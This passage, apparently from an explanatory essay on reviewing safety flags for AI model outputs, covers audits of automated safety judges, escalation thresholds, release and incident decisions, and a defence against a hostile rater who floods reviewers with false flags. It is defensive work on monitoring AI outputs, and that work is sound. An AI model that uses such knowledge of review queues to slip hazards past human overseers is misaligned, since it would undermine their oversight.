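Reviewing only the items on which annotators and models disagree is a good way to find the annotators' slips, but it cannot reveal errors that both make. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark on mental health crises, has this limitation because a psychologist reviewed only the 131 of 600 test items on which human labels differed from those of GPT and Claude models.

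In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the paper's authors each examined 76 responses that an automated judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They disagreed with 0–4% of the "safe" verdicts and 7–20% of the "unsafe" ones, so the judge seemed to err on the side of caution. But a reviewer who finds no hazards among 76 randomly chosen items can't rule out a rate of almost 4%, which would be very high for serious hazards.

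A developer should mix a larger random sample of unflagged answers into the reviewers' queue, without marking which answers had flags. If reviewers find no hazards in 1,000 unflagged answers, the rate of hazards they can recognise is probably below 0.3% among such answers. A sample of this size is unlikely to include any of the few hazards that a mostly competent panel missed, but reviewers would find a category of hazard that no rater recognises if it made up one answer in 200.

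The developer should record each verdict and anything that later confirms or contradicts it, and occasionally retest answers that reviewers have cleared. It can then estimate *d* and *f* more accurately for the next decision. It can estimate *s* by hiding known hazards in the reviewers' queue.

### Training labels, releases and live incidents

A single wrong training label usually does little harm (*H* is small), so the threshold for a review is high. But leaving one disputed item out of training also does almost no harm, so the developer can set it aside until someone has time to review it. If the reviewer confirms a hazard, the developer should correct the label instead of averaging the extreme judgment with nine wrong ones, and then search for similar answers.

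The rating form should also let raters express severity. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. A preference label could come with a separate button for "one of these answers is dangerous". Modelling each rater separately is a less certain remedy, because it widened the agreement gap on borderline posts when Muhumuza and colleagues tried it on hate speech labels.

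Release decisions have a much larger *H*, because a faulty model reaches everyone at once, but investigating a vague worry also takes more work. Suppose a few days' delay is equivalent to 50 ordinary reviews, the harm from a bad release is equivalent to 20,000, and the investigation has an even chance of finding the fault. The threshold is then 50 / (0.5 × 20,000) = 0.5%. If one release in 300 has a serious hidden fault, a complaint that doubles the odds raises the risk from 0.33% to about 0.66%, which justifies the delay but not cancelling the release.

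In a live incident, harm continues while the reviewer works, so the developer should first take a reversible step if it would cause less loss than it can be expected to prevent during the review. Suppose suspending one feature for a day causes 1 unit of loss, and a real hazard would cause 50 units in that day. Suspension is then worthwhile at any risk above 2%, so the 2.6% flag would qualify. Shutting down the whole service would cause far more loss and need much stronger evidence.

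The next table lists conditions that favour each response. In every column, the rating can still be trimmed from the average.

| | File without review | Escalate | Restrict first, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Below c / (sH) | Above c / (sH) | High enough to justify the cost of a pause |
| Kind of hazard | Anyone on the panel would have seen it | Few on the panel could have seen it | Harm may already be under way |
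| The rater's record | Many flags on known harmless items | Few false alarms, or relevant expertise | The same, or independent reports agree |
| The reason given | None, or the answer contradicts it | Specific and easy to check | Logs or other records support it |

### Floods of false flags

If one flag can trigger a review, anyone who wants to exhaust the reviewers can send thousands. The careful panel described earlier produces about 1,085 flags, of which 89 (8%) are correct. If one hostile rater adds 9,000 false flags, precision falls to 0.9%. That is below the 1.25% threshold, so a developer that applied it to the whole queue would stop reviewing flags and miss all 89 hazards.

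The solution is to keep a separate queue for each rater and check a random sample to estimate what share of the flags are correct. If reviewers check about 240 of the hostile rater's flags this way and find none correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.25% are. They can then stop reviewing flags that only that rater has raised, and handle everyone else's as usual. A person with many accounts could get around this, so flags from the public should not share a queue with flags from raters whose identity the developer has checked. Fining people for false alarms would also reduce their number, but it would deter honest raters from flagging when they are unsure.

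### If the harms and probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows that a missed hazard is 100 times as costly as a review, but a developer that refuses to name a figure still has to review some flags and ignore others, and those choices imply one. Reviewing a 2.6% risk makes sense if a missed hazard costs more than about 48 reviews, while for a 0.16% risk the threshold is about 780. For any figure between those two, the developer should review the first flag and file the second. The guess of 100 can therefore be too high by a factor of two, or too low by a factor of almost eight, without changing either decision.

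Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend this kind of check for medical tests. They ask how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten has a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They then compare policies across the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors might hold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the method to escalation, with thresholds of 5–30% for sending a sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% about 2.3 times.

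The method is less helpful for catastrophes. If the harm is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero and every flag qualifies. A team that can review only 1,000 answers a month can instead rank flags by psH / c and work down the list until it runs out of time. Ranking also works when the probabilities are all too high or too low by the same factor.

A fixed threshold has no such protection. Vickers and colleagues describe a cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The model still ranks patients well, but a man whose real risk is 40% hears that it is 4% and decides against a biopsy. A developer that assumes one hazard in 10,000 answers when the truth is one in 1,000 would make the same mistake. It would estimate the chance of a hazard at about 0.27% for the flag whose true chance is 2.6%, and file it. Only a check of unflagged answers or a later incident would reveal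 the error.
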